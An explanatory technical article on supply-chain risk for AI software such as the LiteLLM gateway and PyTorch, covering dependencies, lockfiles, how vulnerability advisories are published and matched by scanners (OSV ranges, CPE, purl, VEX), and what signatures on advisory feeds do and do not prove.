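# Software supply-chain risk for AI systems: matching dependencies to vulnerability advisories and trusting the advisory feed

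## What AI software depends on and how its flaws are announced

Software supply-chain risk is the risk that a program takes on flaws or hostile code from components that other people wrote. Nearly all software carries this risk because developers build programs largely from existing components. A component that a system needs is called a dependency. AI systems have ordinary dependencies, mostly Python packages, and two kinds specific to AI: files that hold a trained model and add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities. Operators learn of flaws in these dependencies mainly by comparing a list of what they run with advisories, which are published records of the versions that a flaw affects. Tools called scanners automate this comparison.

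### The parts of a chatbot service

A company's customer chatbot might send each question to a model gateway, a server that passes requests on to one or more language models and keeps access keys, budgets and logs in one place. BerriAI's LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway. The security firm Socket puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

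Operators usually get LiteLLM, a Python package, from PyPI, the main registry (a public service that distributes packages) for Python. In the dependency file for version 1.82.6, BerriAI lists 12 packages that every installation needs and 25 more for anyone who runs LiteLLM as a gateway server. These are direct dependencies, the ones a developer names. One of the 25 is FastAPI, a framework for building web services. FastAPI needs Starlette, a smaller toolkit that matches each incoming request to the code that should handle it. BerriAI's file doesn't list Starlette, but every LiteLLM gateway runs it. Starlette is a transitive dependency, one that is installed because another dependency needs it.

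Many AI projects keep no dependency file. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, collected the source repositories of 52 open language models and found a dependency file in only 30, with 11.9 entries on average. To learn which packages the code used, they examined its import statements and found 482 distinct packages, 94 of which ship with Python. This method finds only the packages that a project's own code imports by name.

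The Python code depends on native libraries, which developers write in languages such as C or Rust and ship as machine code. LiteLLM (2026) described one in a report on an April 2026 outage. Its gateway reaches its database through a Python package called Prisma, which starts a separate engine written in Rust. A list of Python packages includes Prisma but not the Rust components inside the engine, so a tool that reads only that list would miss a flaw in those components.

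Many operators download all of this as a container image, a packaged file system that holds the gateway, Python, all the packages and a small operating system. The operating system comes from a separate supplier, which has its own way of fixing flaws. Debian, a Linux distribution, often repairs an old version of a program instead of moving to the new one. For a Starlette flaw from May 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-48710* lists a build of version 0.26.1 as fixed, while the Python advisory for the same flaw lists 0.26.1 as affected. Both are correct because Debian's build includes the fix but keeps the old version number.

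If the company runs a model on its own machines, the gateway sends requests to a model server such as vLLM. The server loads model files, which contain large tables of numerical weights, along with configuration and sometimes code. People commonly download these files from Hugging Face, a public hosting site. Liu and colleagues left Hugging Face's models out of their study because most have no accessible source repository, so outsiders have no source code from which to determine their dependencies. If the chatbot can act as an agent, for example by looking up an order, the company may also install skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that give an agent an ability. Much of a skill may be plain English that the model reads and follows.

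### Version ranges, pinning and lockfiles

A dependency file usually allows a range of versions. BerriAI's file accepts any version of tokenizers, FastAPI 0.120.1 or later, and only version 0.1.35 of litellm-enterprise. Naming one exact version is called pinning. Where the file leaves a choice, the installer normally takes the newest version that satisfies all the ranges, so two people who install from the same file a month apart can get different versions.

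The release notes for LiteLLM's *v1.101.0rc1* give two ways to deploy, a container image with a version tag or a pip command with an exact version. The pip command pins the LiteLLM gateway itself but lets the installer choose the versions of FastAPI and Starlette. A lockfile pins those too. A tool works out the complete set of packages once, including transitive dependencies, and records the exact version of each, usually with a fingerprint of the file. Later installations then reproduce that set.

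A lockfile also keeps flawed versions in place. Starlette's maintainer released the fix for the May flaw in version 1.0.1 on 21 May, but a lockfile from April will keep installing an older version until somebody regenerates it. Builds that always install the newest release avoid this problem, but they also install a malicious release within minutes of its publication. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* traces the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM to a build script that installed the newest version of Trivy, a security scanner, without pinning the version or checking the file.

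A container tag does not reliably pin an image, because the publisher can move the tag to a different image. In October 2026, the "latest" and "main-stable" tags on LiteLLM's images pointed to a malicious build for about two and a half hours. To get the same image every time, an operator has to request it by its digest, a value computed from the image's contents.

### From discovery to alert

Liu and colleagues divide the life of a vulnerability, an unintended flaw that an attacker can exploit, into introduction, discovery, fix and disclosure. A flaw that LiteLLM's team fixed in April 2026 went through all four stages, and public records show who acted at each one.

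1. A version of LiteLLM numbered 1.81.16 came out with code that pasted the caller's access key directly into a database query. An outsider with no account could use this to read the gateway's database, including the credentials it manages.
2. Tencent YunDing Security Lab found the flaw, according to the credit in OSV's *LiteLLM has SQL Injection in Proxy API key verification* (2026). OSV is a public database that collects advisories by package name and version. The report reached the developers through their bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for such finds.
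3. The developers reviewed the report, repaired the code and released version 1.83.7. Dholakia and Jaffer, in *Security Update*, explain that they published the advisory only after that, so that users would have a remedy on the day they heard of the problem.
4. Staff at GitHub, the site that hosts LiteLLM's code, reviewed the advisory on 24 April and added it to GitHub's advisory database. OSV imports that database and serves each record in a form that programs can read.
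5. GitHub also assigned a CVE number, the common identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. GitHub reserved CVE-2026-42208 on 25 April and published the record on 8 May, as Lutra Security's *LiteLLM* (2026) reproduces it.
6. The flaw entered the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) the same day. Also on 8 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA put it on its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to data that the security firm Intruder reprints.
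7. The operator's scanner compares an inventory with these records. The inventory can be a lockfile, a list of installed packages or a software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of a system's components. If it contains LiteLLM 1.82.3, the scanner finds that this falls between 1.81.16 and 1.83.7 and raises an alert.

The CVE record appeared two weeks after the reviewed advisory. A scanner that read GitHub's or OSV's data could have raised the alert on 24 April, but one that relied on the NVD alone could not have done so before 8 May, by which time attackers were already using the flaw. The NVD's analysts then take more time to add product names and severity. For another Starlette flaw, recorded in NVD's *CVE-2026-48818* (2026), the first analysis came nine days after GitHub's submission on 17 June.

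Scanner vendors mostly keep their own copies of these records. GitLab's dependency-scanning record, *CVE-2026-42208*, has the same version range as OSV's. Safety files the flaw under its own number in *LiteLLM has SQL Injection in Proxy API key verification* (2026). In *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems*, Mandl, Mandl and colleagues (2026) insist on distinguishing a vulnerability from an advisory because one flaw may have several records, which may not agree.

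LiteLLM's developers plan to distribute fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing the patch and the advisory (LiteLLM, 2026). They argue that AI agents can turn a public patch into a working attack before users have upgraded. The plan may well protect organisations with access to the registry, but everyone else would run flawed code in the meantime, with no advisory for a scanner to find.

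The Starlette flaw of May 2026 took longer to disclose because it was in a dependency of the AI software. The security firm X41 D-Sec found it on 27 January while auditing vLLM and told Starlette's maintainer on 4 February, according to the timeline in SecWest's *BadHost*. The maintainer proposed a patch on 1 March and released it on 21 May, and public disclosure followed a day later. SecWest sharply criticises the delay. OSTIF, which managed the audit, is more sympathetic in *BADHOST* (2026), saying that the maintainer was working through many other reports and owed nothing to the projects that rely on Starlette.

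OSV's *BadHost* (2026), the Python advisory, appeared on 22 May with three other identifiers for the same flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48710* (2026) followed on 4 June. vLLM and LiteLLM each received a separate CVE number for their share of the problem, and LiteLLM's record in the Python database, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026), came out on 29 June. An operator whose inventory included Starlette could have had an alert in May, while one whose inventory listed only the packages BerriAI names might have waited five weeks for an advisory naming LiteLLM.

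Assessments of its severity also differed. The Starlette project's own advisory scored it 6.5 out of 10, and X41 D-Sec's *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* gives it 7, "High", while SecWest reports that the discoverers consider it critical. LiteLLM's developers wrote that the gateway was open to attack only under three specific conditions. Much of this disagreement arises because the assessments are of different things. The flaw makes Starlette misidentify the address a visitor requested, and the harm depends on whether the software built on Starlette uses that address to decide whom to let in. The Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, NCSC, adds that organisations using applications with Starlette inside may have to wait for their supplier to ship the fix.

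### Three dangers

The two flaws above are vulnerabilities caused by mistakes in legitimate code. Each mistake stayed in release after release (fifteen, for LiteLLM's database flaw) and does no harm until an attacker finds a way to reach it. Upgrading to a fixed release removes it.

In a malicious release, an attacker gains control of how a trusted package is published and puts out a version containing hostile code, as happened to LiteLLM in March and October 2026. The harm can begin as soon as the package is installed, so upgrading afterwards is not enough. A researcher at the security firm Aikido advised anyone who installed the October release to also replace every credential it could have read. Advisories cover these attacks too. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, forwarded the Python database's record of the March attack to a security mailing list on 25 March.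 But such a record can only follow the attack, and by LiteLLM's account the March releases were on PyPI for about 40 minutes before PyPI staff quarantined them.

The remaining danger is a model file or skill that is unsafe to load, even without a programming mistake or a hijacked package. Some model formats, including Python's pickle format, can contain instructions that the computer runs when it opens the file, and a skill can tell an agent to do something its owner would not want. Advisories describe named packages with numbered versions, but a model file or skill may have no dependable name or version, which leaves a scanner little to match. An attack can also combine these dangers. SecWest warns that the Starlette flaw could expose, on some servers, the function that loads a model from any web address, and an attacker could use that function to deliver an unsafe file.

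### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, and with the common SHA-256 method, the hash is always 64 characters long and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches it. After the March attack, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) listed the SHA-256 hashes of the releases its developers had audited so that users could check their copies. If a lockfile includes hashes, the installer can reject a package that somebody altered after the developer wrote the lockfile. This does not help if the developer wrote the lockfile on the day of an attack and recorded the malicious file's hash.

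A hash also doesn't show who published it, so a publisher can add a digital signature. The publisher computes the signature from the file and a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The check fails if even one byte of the file has changed.

A valid signature does not show that a file is harmless. LiteLLM's developers wrote that in the October attack their own release pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. They replaced the signing key two days later, and from mid-November they moved to keyless signing, in which a short-lived certificate ties each signature to the identity of the build process. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but a build process under an attacker's control would still sign whatever it produced.

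### What an operator has to find out

Protection by scanners and advisories depends on three questions, the first of which is what software is installed. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, a package from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM's developers could immediately tell users that their gateway does not install the package, but they cautioned anyone who had installed it in the same environment for other purposes. The gateway's dependency file does not list such packages, so users have to check the machine itself. OSTIF similarly advises that listing the packages on the host computer is not enough to find every copy of Starlette, because container images hold their own copies.

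How much an operator knows about flaws in those parts depends on whether anyone has published an advisory, how soon they did so, and whether the name and version range it lists match what the operator has. Advisories come from volunteers, companies and public agencies, who work at different speeds.

A scanner also needs a trustworthy source of advisories. It downloads them as files, much as an installer downloads packages. Someone could alter those files in transit or keep serving an old copy, and a scanner with an outdated copy would report no problems in a gateway that attackers were already breaking into.

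## How a dependency is matched to an advisory

A scanner with a current copy of the advisories still has to work out which of them apply. It builds an inventory, chooses an identifier for each component, selects the advisories that name the component and compares version numbers. It then merges records that describe the same flaw, and can also drop alerts that a supplier has declared irrelevant to its product. Each step is a fairly simple comparison, and most of the trouble comes from names and version numbers, because every packaging system writes them differently.

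A flaw in PyTorch illustrates all of these steps. vLLM and many other model servers use the PyTorch library for their calculations. Its function `torch.load` opens saved model files. Because pickle files can run instructions, PyTorch's `weights_only` option restricts what a file can do, and the documentation treated loading with this option as safe. *PyTorch* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2025) reproduces a report by Ji'an Zhou describing how a file could run commands on the computer even with the option on. GitHub published the advisory as CVE-2025-32434 on 18 April 2025, and PyTorch's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0.

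### Building the inventory

pip-audit, a scanner for Python that the security firm Trail of Bits helps to maintain, can examine either the packages installed on a machine or a dependency file. Installed packages have exact versions, but a dependency file may give only ranges. For an entry such as "3.0 or later", Trivy typically skips the vulnerability check to avoid raising a false alert. BerriAI's file accepts FastAPI 0.120.1 or later, so a scan of that file alone may produce no FastAPI alert, whichever version the gateway really runs. Scanning a lockfile or the running container avoids this problem.

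Some components get into the inventory without any vulnerability check. According to Trivy's *Python* documentation page, Trivy can include packages from Conda, a packaging system popular among data scientists, in an SBOM but does not scan them for vulnerabilities. pip-audit has a mode that skips any dependency specified by URL, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *pypi pip-audit 2.4.5*. An operator who sees no alerts therefore needs to know how many components the scanner skipped.

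### Naming a component: CPE and purl

PyTorch is called `torch` on PyPI, but vulnerability records identify it in different ways. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a copy of the official CVE record, gives "pytorch" as both the vendor and the product. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), which OSV generated from the same CVE record, gives the vendor as "linuxfoundation". GitLab's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists the flaw under the Python package name "torch", and a second GitLab page lists it under "pytorch". A scanner that only compared the text of the names would miss some of these records for a machine that runs `torch`.

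The NVD identifies products with Common Platform Enumeration (CPE). Cheikes, Waltermire and Scarfone (2011), in *Common Platform Enumeration*, set out the current naming rules. A CPE name has eleven fields, which FOSSA, a vendor of tools for managing open-source components, lists in full. They include vendor, product, version, language and target hardware. The name in OSV's PyTorch record is:

```
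cpe:2.3:a:linuxfoundation:pytorch:*:*:*:*:*:python:*:*
```

The "a" stands for application, "python" is the platform the product runs on, and an asterisk means any value. The version field also has an asterisk, and the record lists the actual range of affected versions next to the name.

NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, publishes and maintains the official dictionary of CPE names, according to MITRE's *Common Platform Enumeration*. This gives a product one authoritative name, but a scanner needs a lookup table, or has to guess, to connect a Python package called `torch` to the vendor name "linuxfoundation". If the NVD's analysts have not yet added a CPE name to a CVE record, a scanner that relies on CPE cannot match that record to a dependency.

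A package URL, or purl, avoids the lookup. The *Package-URL specification* (Ecma International, 2025) defines seven parts, three of which are required: the constant "pkg", the package type and the name. The purl for the PyPI release of PyTorch 2.5.1 is `pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1`. The publisher chooses a name on the registry, and anyone who knows the registry and the name can write the same purl without a central body assigning it. Ecma International, a standards body, adopted purl as a formal standard in December 2025.

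A purl can include optional details that matter for matching. Ecma International's example identifier for Debian's package of curl, a download tool, includes the processor type and the Debian release. A purl can therefore distinguish Debian's build of a program from the one its developers published. CPE is better suited to products that no registry distributes, such as commercial programs, operating systems and hardware, so a scanner that must cover a whole company usually needs both schemes.

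Neither a purl nor a CPE name shows whether one version comes before another. The version in a purl is a "plain and opaque string", that is, the standard attaches no meaning to its characters. An earlier text, the *PURL Specification*, explains that package types follow different conventions, so "there is no reliable and uniform way" to compare versions across all of them. The purl syntax also has no rule for matching a version against a range. CPE has a separate document for comparing names, *Common Platform Enumeration* (Parmelee, Booth and colleagues, 2011).

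Ecma International is working on a companion notation for version ranges. Under its *Version Range (VERS) Specification (Inlined)*, the affected PyTorch versions would be `vers:pypi/<2.6.0`. The part before the slash determines the ordering rules, and a tool has to report an error if asked to compare versions from different schemes. Ecma International has so far included VERS inside another standard as text "pending standardization", so scanners still depend mostly on the ranges in advisory records.

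### Selecting the advisories

A scanner uses each component's identifier to find its advisories. It has to match the packaging system as well as the name. *Open Source Vulnerability format* (Chang and Cox, 2026) gives the example of `zlib`, which is one package on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and an unrelated one on PyPI. The format calls each packaging system an ecosystem and requires every package entry in a record to name one.

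Matching also depends on who supplied the package, as Debian's repaired build of Starlette 0.26.1 showed. Trivy's documentation gives a similar example, requests, a Python package for fetching web pages. The package's developers fixed CVE-2023-32681 in version 2.31.0, and Red Hat, another Linux supplier, applied the same fix to its own build of version 2.20.0. A scanner that applied the Python advisory to Red Hat's build would raise a false alert. Trivy therefore uses the operating system supplier's advisories for any package from that supplier.

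This choice can hide real flaws if the supplier publishes late or never. Trivy has a "comprehensive" setting that also consults sources such as GitHub's advisories, but it produces more false alerts. An operator with an old container image from a slow supplier may well prefer that setting, at least for internet-facing programs.

### The OSV record

Chang and Cox designed the OSV format so that databases could exchange advisories without a separate converter for each pair. The *OSV Schema* page from OpenSSF, the industry group that now maintains the format, lists 18 sources that export it, including GitHub's and Python's advisory databases. Only a few of the format's fields determine whether a dependency matches an advisory.

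| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `package` | The ecosystem and name, such as PyPI and `torch`, with an optional purl |
| `introduced` | The first version that has the flaw; "0" means from the very beginning |
| `fixed` | The first version without the flaw |
| `last_affected` | The last version known to have the flaw, for use when no fix exists yet |
| `versions` | Affected versions, written out one by one |
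| `aliases` | Identifiers of the same flaw in other databases |
| `withdrawn` | The time at which the publisher retracted the record |

The test that Chang and Cox specify comes to this:

```
match(component, v, record):
    for each entry in record.affected:
        if entry.package = component:
            if v is in entry.versions: return YES
            for each range in entry.ranges:
                if in_range(v, range): return YES
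    return NO

in_range(v, range):
    if range has limits and v is below none of them: return NO
    state = SAFE
    for each event, from lowest version to highest:
        introduced X:     if v >= X, state = AFFECTED
        fixed X:          if v >= X, state = SAFE
        last_affected X:  if v >  X, state = SAFE
    return state = AFFECTED
```

The state can change several times because developers often maintain more than one line of releases. Suppose a flaw appeared in 1.0.0, developers fixed it in 1.0.2, it came back in 3.0.0, and they fixed it again in 3.2.5. For version 2.0.0, the state becomes AFFECTED at 1.0.0 and SAFE at 1.0.2, and the later events do not apply. For version 3.1.0, the state becomes AFFECTED again at 3.0.0 and stays AFFECTED because the second fix came in a later version.

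The test for whether a version is affected needs an upper bound. *Support limit and last_affected range events* (nscuro, 2022) describes an advisory for Guava, a Java library, that gave the affected versions as 29.0 and earlier. The range in its OSV record had only "introduced: 0", and the limit of 29.0 was in a field that scanners are supposed to ignore when they test a version. nscuro pointed out that a scanner that followed the rules would flag every version ever released, including those after 29.0.

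The test also does not check `withdrawn`, so a scanner has to discard withdrawn records separately. Before release 2.4.5, pip-audit did not do this correctly and kept reporting flaws after publishers had withdrawn the records.

### Comparing versions

Version numbers do not sort like decimal numbers. GitHub's PyTorch record lists affected versions in text order, so 1.10.0 appears between 1.1.0 and 1.2.0. Version 1.10.0 actually came out after 1.9.1, so a scanner that tested ranges by text order would get wrong answers.

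Chang and Cox therefore require each range to have a type. SEMVER ranges follow Semantic Versioning, a convention with strict ordering rules. ECOSYSTEM ranges use the rules of the packaging system, which for PyPI means the Python standard PEP 440. GIT ranges use commits in a source code repository instead of version numbers.

The advisory author's choice between `fixed` and `last_affected` also affects which versions match. With `fixed`, every version below the first repaired one counts as affected, including versions the author didn't know about. With `last_affected`, every version above the stated one counts as safe, even if nobody has repaired the flaw. Chang and Cox warn that this can make scanners miss flaws, and OSV prefers `fixed` in its rules for good records for the same reason. Authors still need `last_affected` for flaws without a fix, because the alternative is to declare all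 future versions affected.

### Three versions of PyTorch

GitHub's record and the PyPI Advisory Database's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025) give the same affected range, introduced at 0 and fixed at 2.6.0. Both also list 38 affected versions by name, from 1.0.0 to 2.5.1. OSV's version of the CVE record gives the same range but converts its end to a position in PyTorch's source code.

Version 2.5.1 is on the list, so the test returns YES immediately. The range gives the same answer, since 2.5.1 is above 0 and below 2.6.0. Version 2.6.0 is not on the list and meets the condition for `fixed`, so the test returns NO.

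Version 2.5.1+cu121 is less obvious. PyTorch's developers publish separate builds for different versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its graphics chips, and "+cu121" marks a build for CUDA 12.1. This build has the flaw because its code for opening model files is the same, but its version string is not among the 38 on the list. Chang and Cox recommend the list so that tools don't need each ecosystem's ordering rules, yet a scanner that only looked for an exact match on it would miss this build.

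The range includes the build 2.5.1+cu121 because PEP 440 orders it just after 2.5.1 and before 2.6.0. If the record had used `last_affected: 2.5.1` instead, the build would have counted as safe. An author could easily have written the record that way, since the prose description of the flaw refers to "version 2.5.1 and prior".

| Installed version | On the list by name | Range with `fixed: 2.6.0` | Range with `last_affected: 2.5.1` |
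|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5.1 | Yes | Affected | Affected |
| 2.5.1+cu121 | No | Affected | Safe (wrong) |
| 2.6.0 | No | Safe | Safe |

The wrong answer in the table comes from applying the OSV test literally, and a scanner may implement the test differently. Under Semantic Versioning, a suffix after a plus sign does not affect version order, so a scanner that used those rules for Python packages would treat 2.5.1+cu121 as equal to 2.5.1 and get the right answer by accident. The Python library that pip uses for version requirements also ignores the suffix when it checks a condition such as "2.5.1 or lower", so a scanner that translated `last_affected` into such a condition would flag the CUDA build.

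By default, pip-audit queries PyPI for advisories on each installed version, but PyPI has no data on releases it does not host, such as the CUDA builds that PyTorch's developers distribute from their own download site. For these builds, pip-audit prints a notice that it did not find the dependency on PyPI and could not audit it. This is better than reporting the package as safe, but an automated check that only counts vulnerabilities would probably ignore the notice.

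pip-audit can also use OSV as its source. OSV's query service accepts a package name with a version and performs a "fuzzy match" against known versions, but its interface description does not define how that match handles a suffix. The surest way for an operator to find out is to install the CUDA build in a test environment, run the scanner and see whether CVE-2025-32434 appears.

### Merging duplicate records

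A scanner that reads several databases can find the PyTorch flaw at least four times, because GitHub, the Python database, the CVE list and Bitnami (a supplier of packaged server software) each have their own identifier for it. The GitHub, Python and CVE records each list the other three identifiers as aliases, so a scanner can use them to show one alert. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) also lists an identifier from a European database and one from Debian.

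Chang and Cox define two records as aliases only if the vulnerabilities they describe affect every component in the same way and the same patch resolves both. The relation works in both directions, and if A is an alias of B and B is an alias of C, then A is an alias of C.

A Linux supplier's advisory does not fit this definition because the supplier's package has its own versions and its own fix. It may also cover several flaws. If Debian listed two unrelated CVE numbers as aliases of a single advisory, the chain rule would make them aliases of each other, and a scanner could report only one of the two flaws. Chang and Cox provide a separate field, `upstream`, for these links, and a third, `related`, for flaws that are merely similar.

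Merged records can still conflict. GitHub scores the PyTorch flaw 9.3 out of 10 using version 4 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, while the Python database scores it 9.8 using version 3.1. The difference is harmless here because both scores are rated critical. But when two databases differ on which versions are affected, a scanner has to choose between them. Chang and Cox's rule that the more recently modified record is authoritative applies only to records with the same identifier.

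### Software that the inventory misses

Matching works only for software in the inventory. A list of Python packages usually leaves out compiled C or Rust libraries, as with the engine inside Prisma. Developers also copy other people's source code into their own repositories (vendoring), and the copy has no package name or version. Software compiled by hand or downloaded into a folder has no entry in any package manager.

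C and C++ dependencies are especially difficult to match because the languages have no central registry, so OSV added commit ranges to its advisories. A commit is a saved state of a project's source code, identified by a long hash. A commit range starts at the commit that introduced a flaw and ends at the one that fixed it. A scanner can test a copy of the code without a version number by checking whether the copy's commit descends from the commit that introduced the flaw but not from the one that fixed it.

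OSV's developers added such ranges to more than 30,000 NVD advisories by automatically matching version tags in source repositories with patch information in NVD records. They then tried the result on two projects.

- Yuzu, a games console emulator, includes other projects as submodules, which are links to exact commits. OSV-Scanner, OSV's own scanner, read the commits and found a flaw in each of two submodules, cpp-httplib and ffmpeg.
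- OpenCV, a library for computer vision, has copies of other projects' files without their history. OSV-Scanner estimated the version of each copy from hashes of the files and found flaws in its copies of six libraries, including libpng and protobuf.

The estimate comes with a score, where 1 is a perfect match, so changes to the copied files would make the result less certain. If a change fixed the vulnerability, the scanner might raise a false alert. Both examples start from source code, but an operator who downloads a finished Python package has only the compiled library, with no commits or source files to examine.

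Developers often copy a fix from the main line of the code to older release lines, and each copy is a new commit with a different hash. Chang and Cox require the record to list all of these commits, since otherwise a scanner would keep flagging older releases that have been fixed. Automatically converted records can be imprecise. For the PyTorch flaw, OSV's version of the CVE record lists a different fixing commit from the one that GitHub's advisory links to. OSV probably used the commit from which PyTorch's developers released 2.6.0, because its record gives that version number as the source of the range. As a result, the record lists eight test releases of 2.6.0 as affected, although some of them may already have contained the fix.

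The same record's list of affected tags does not include v2.5.1, the last release before the fix. This is probably because PyTorch's developers prepare each release on its own branch, so the final commit of 2.5.1 is not an ancestor of the final commit of 2.6.0. A scanner that looked up "v2.5.1" in this list would find no match. Chang and Cox recommend that scanners not rely on tag names in such records and instead test the commit itself, which requires a copy of the project's repository.

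### Reachability and VEX

A correct match may still be irrelevant if the vulnerable code is not reachable, meaning the running program cannot execute it. The chatbot company's gateway might have PyTorch installed only because another package needs it, and might never open a model file, so it would never call the vulnerable function, `torch.load`. A tool can estimate reachability by searching a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, for a path from the start of the program to the vulnerable function. OSV-Scanner does this for Go and Rust programs.

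A reachability tool has to know which function is vulnerable. The Go project's records include the affected functions, according to Chang and Cox. The three PyTorch records in OSV format have no such list. They mention `torch.load` only in their prose, so a tool has to get the function's name from the text or from its vendor's own research. OSV's rules for good records set package-level accuracy as the minimum and leave checking that listed functions exist to a future edition. If a record misspelled a function's name, a reachability tool would find no calls to it and might drop a genuine alert.

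A supplier can also publish its own assessment in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which names a product and a vulnerability and gives one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. For "not affected", the supplier normally adds a reason, for example that the product leaves out the vulnerable code, never executes it, or gives an attacker no way to control what reaches it. A scanner compares these statements with its alerts and hides the alerts that the supplier has ruled out. It should merge duplicate records first, because the supplier may use the CVE number while the scanner's alert uses GitHub's identifier for the same vulnerability.

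The main argument for filtering is that it saves people's time. A gateway with hundreds of transitive dependencies can produce a long list of alerts, many for functions it never calls. Staff who must read them all will take longer to reach the dangerous ones and may stop reading. The supplier also knows its product better than its customers do, and one analysis by LiteLLM's developers can save thousands of operators from repeating it.

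Some assessments don't fit the four statuses, however. The right status for the Starlette flaw is "affected" for operators who meet LiteLLM's three conditions and "not affected" for everyone else, so a single statement for the whole product would mislead one group unless operators also read the explanation.

The argument against filtering is that a wrong "not affected" assessment removes the alert, so nobody has a reason to investigate. A false alert wastes someone's time, but they can check it and dismiss it. Call graphs are also less reliable for Python than for Go or Rust, because a Python program can choose a function by name at runtime. For example, a model server might choose its loading function based on the type of file it receives, and static analysis could miss that path.

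The PyTorch flaw shows how a careful assessment can become wrong. Until April 2025, a supplier that knew pickle files were dangerous could have confirmed that its product always used `weights_only` and, relying on PyTorch's documentation, declared the product unaffected. Zhou's report removed the basis for that declaration, although the product had not changed. A supplier might also have argued that only trusted staff could choose which model file to load, but SecWest warned that the Starlette flaw could let an outsider choose it on some servers.

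Using reachability to prioritize alerts is therefore safer than using it to dismiss them. "Not affected" statements need review whenever the product, its configuration or the understanding of the flaw changes. Where a fixed version exists and the upgrade is easy, as it may be from PyTorch 2.5.1 to 2.6.0, installing it can take less work than proving that the vulnerable code is unreachable.

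## What a signature on an advisory feed proves

A scanner that applies every matching rule correctly can still give wrong results if somebody has tampered with the advisories it reads. It usually downloads them as an advisory feed, a machine-readable collection that the publisher keeps adding to. The feed may come from the publisher's server, a mirror (a copy on another server) or the scanner's vendor. A valid signature shows who issued the file, but not that the file is the newest or that its advisories are correct.

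### Who could tamper with a feed

Most of the theory comes from research on software updates, because clients fetch feeds and updates the same way, by repeatedly asking a server for the latest files. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) assumes an attacker who can answer the client's requests. An attacker might do this by running a mirror, diverting network traffic or breaking into the server that hosts the feed.

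An attacker might also obtain one of the publisher's signing keys, but would still have to deliver a forged file to a client to do any harm. Samuel and colleagues count anyone who can get arbitrary files signed as having the key, even if the key never leaves the publisher. In August 2008 an attacker broke into a signing system at Red Hat and signed malicious copies of OpenSSH, a remote-login program, although Red Hat believed its hardware had kept the key itself safe.

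If someone deleted the record for the PyTorch flaw from the advisory feed, a scanner would report nothing for version 2.5.1. Changing the record's `fixed` value from 2.6.0 to 2.5.0, or filling in its `withdrawn` field, would have the same effect without changing the number of records in the feed.

A false advisory wastes staff time, and it can stop a working service if the operator automatically blocks software with reported malware. It can also cause a harmful upgrade if a team lets a program update dependencies as soon as an advisory lists a fixed version. A forged record presenting LiteLLM 1.82.7 as the fix for a serious flaw would have made such a program install one of the malicious releases of March 2026. The attacker would have had to act in the short time before PyPI quarantined those releases.

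A client with a stale feed misses corrections as well as new flaws. OSV's *MAL-2025-7075* (2025) reported malicious code in an npm package on 14 August 2025, and the publisher withdrew the record on 30 April 2026. A client still using a copy from between those dates would continue to report the package as malicious. Staleness is also the easiest of these harms to suffer by accident, because a download job that breaks unnoticed leaves a scanner with the same outdated data as an attack that blocks updates.

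### HTTPS and signed records

With HTTPS, the server presents a certificate for its domain name, and the connection is encrypted. This stops someone on the network from reading or altering the feed, if the certificate is genuine. Certificate authorities, the organisations that issue certificates, sometimes fail. Samuel and colleagues mention that VeriSign once issued a certificate in Microsoft's name to an impostor. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, note that browsers trust hundreds of authorities, directly or indirectly, and that an attacker who compromises any one of them can obtain a certificate for any site.

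HTTPS also authenticates the server, but that doesn't help if an attacker controls the server. The server's private key has to be in its memory while it runs, where an intruder could steal it. Even without stealing the key, the intruder can answer requests through the server.

HTTPS protects a file only while it is being downloaded. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, classify ways of distributing software by how many parties handle a file. They rate signing as "optional" to "important" when users download directly from a central registry and "important" when files pass through mirrors, company caches or a disk carried to a network with no internet connection. An advisory may also pass through several parties, for example from GitHub to OSV to a scanner vendor to a company's internal mirror, and HTTPS protects each transfer separately.

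If each record carries its own signature, a mirror could no longer change the `fixed` value in the PyTorch advisory, because the signature check would fail. But the mirror could leave the record out, and a client that has never seen the advisory has no reason to look for it. The mirror could also supply an older, validly signed version of the record from before the publisher extended the affected range.

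A client that checks signed records must also know whose signatures to accept. *GCVE* (Dulaunoy, 2026) describes a decentralised alternative to CVE in which approved publishers assign their own identifiers and publish their own records. A signed directory lists these publishers and where to find their records, and each user decides which publishers to trust. The directory's signature therefore covers only the list, and each publisher remains responsible for its own records.

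### A signed index with a number and a date

A publisher can prevent silent deletions by signing an index that contains the hash of every record. If a mirror drops a record, the client finds an entry in the index with no matching file. If the mirror substitutes an older version of a record, its hash doesn't match the one in the index.

The index can become large. In 2010, Samuel and colleagues built a prototype for PyPI, which then had just over 8,000 libraries, and the file listing their metadata was about 1.5 MB, or 460 KB compressed. At the same size per entry, an index of 300,000 advisories would be about 56 MB uncompressed, and it would change with every new advisory. A publisher can divide the index by ecosystem. Alternatively, it can put all the records in one archive and sign the archive's hash, which makes the index tiny, but clients must then download the whole archive again whenever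 a record changes.

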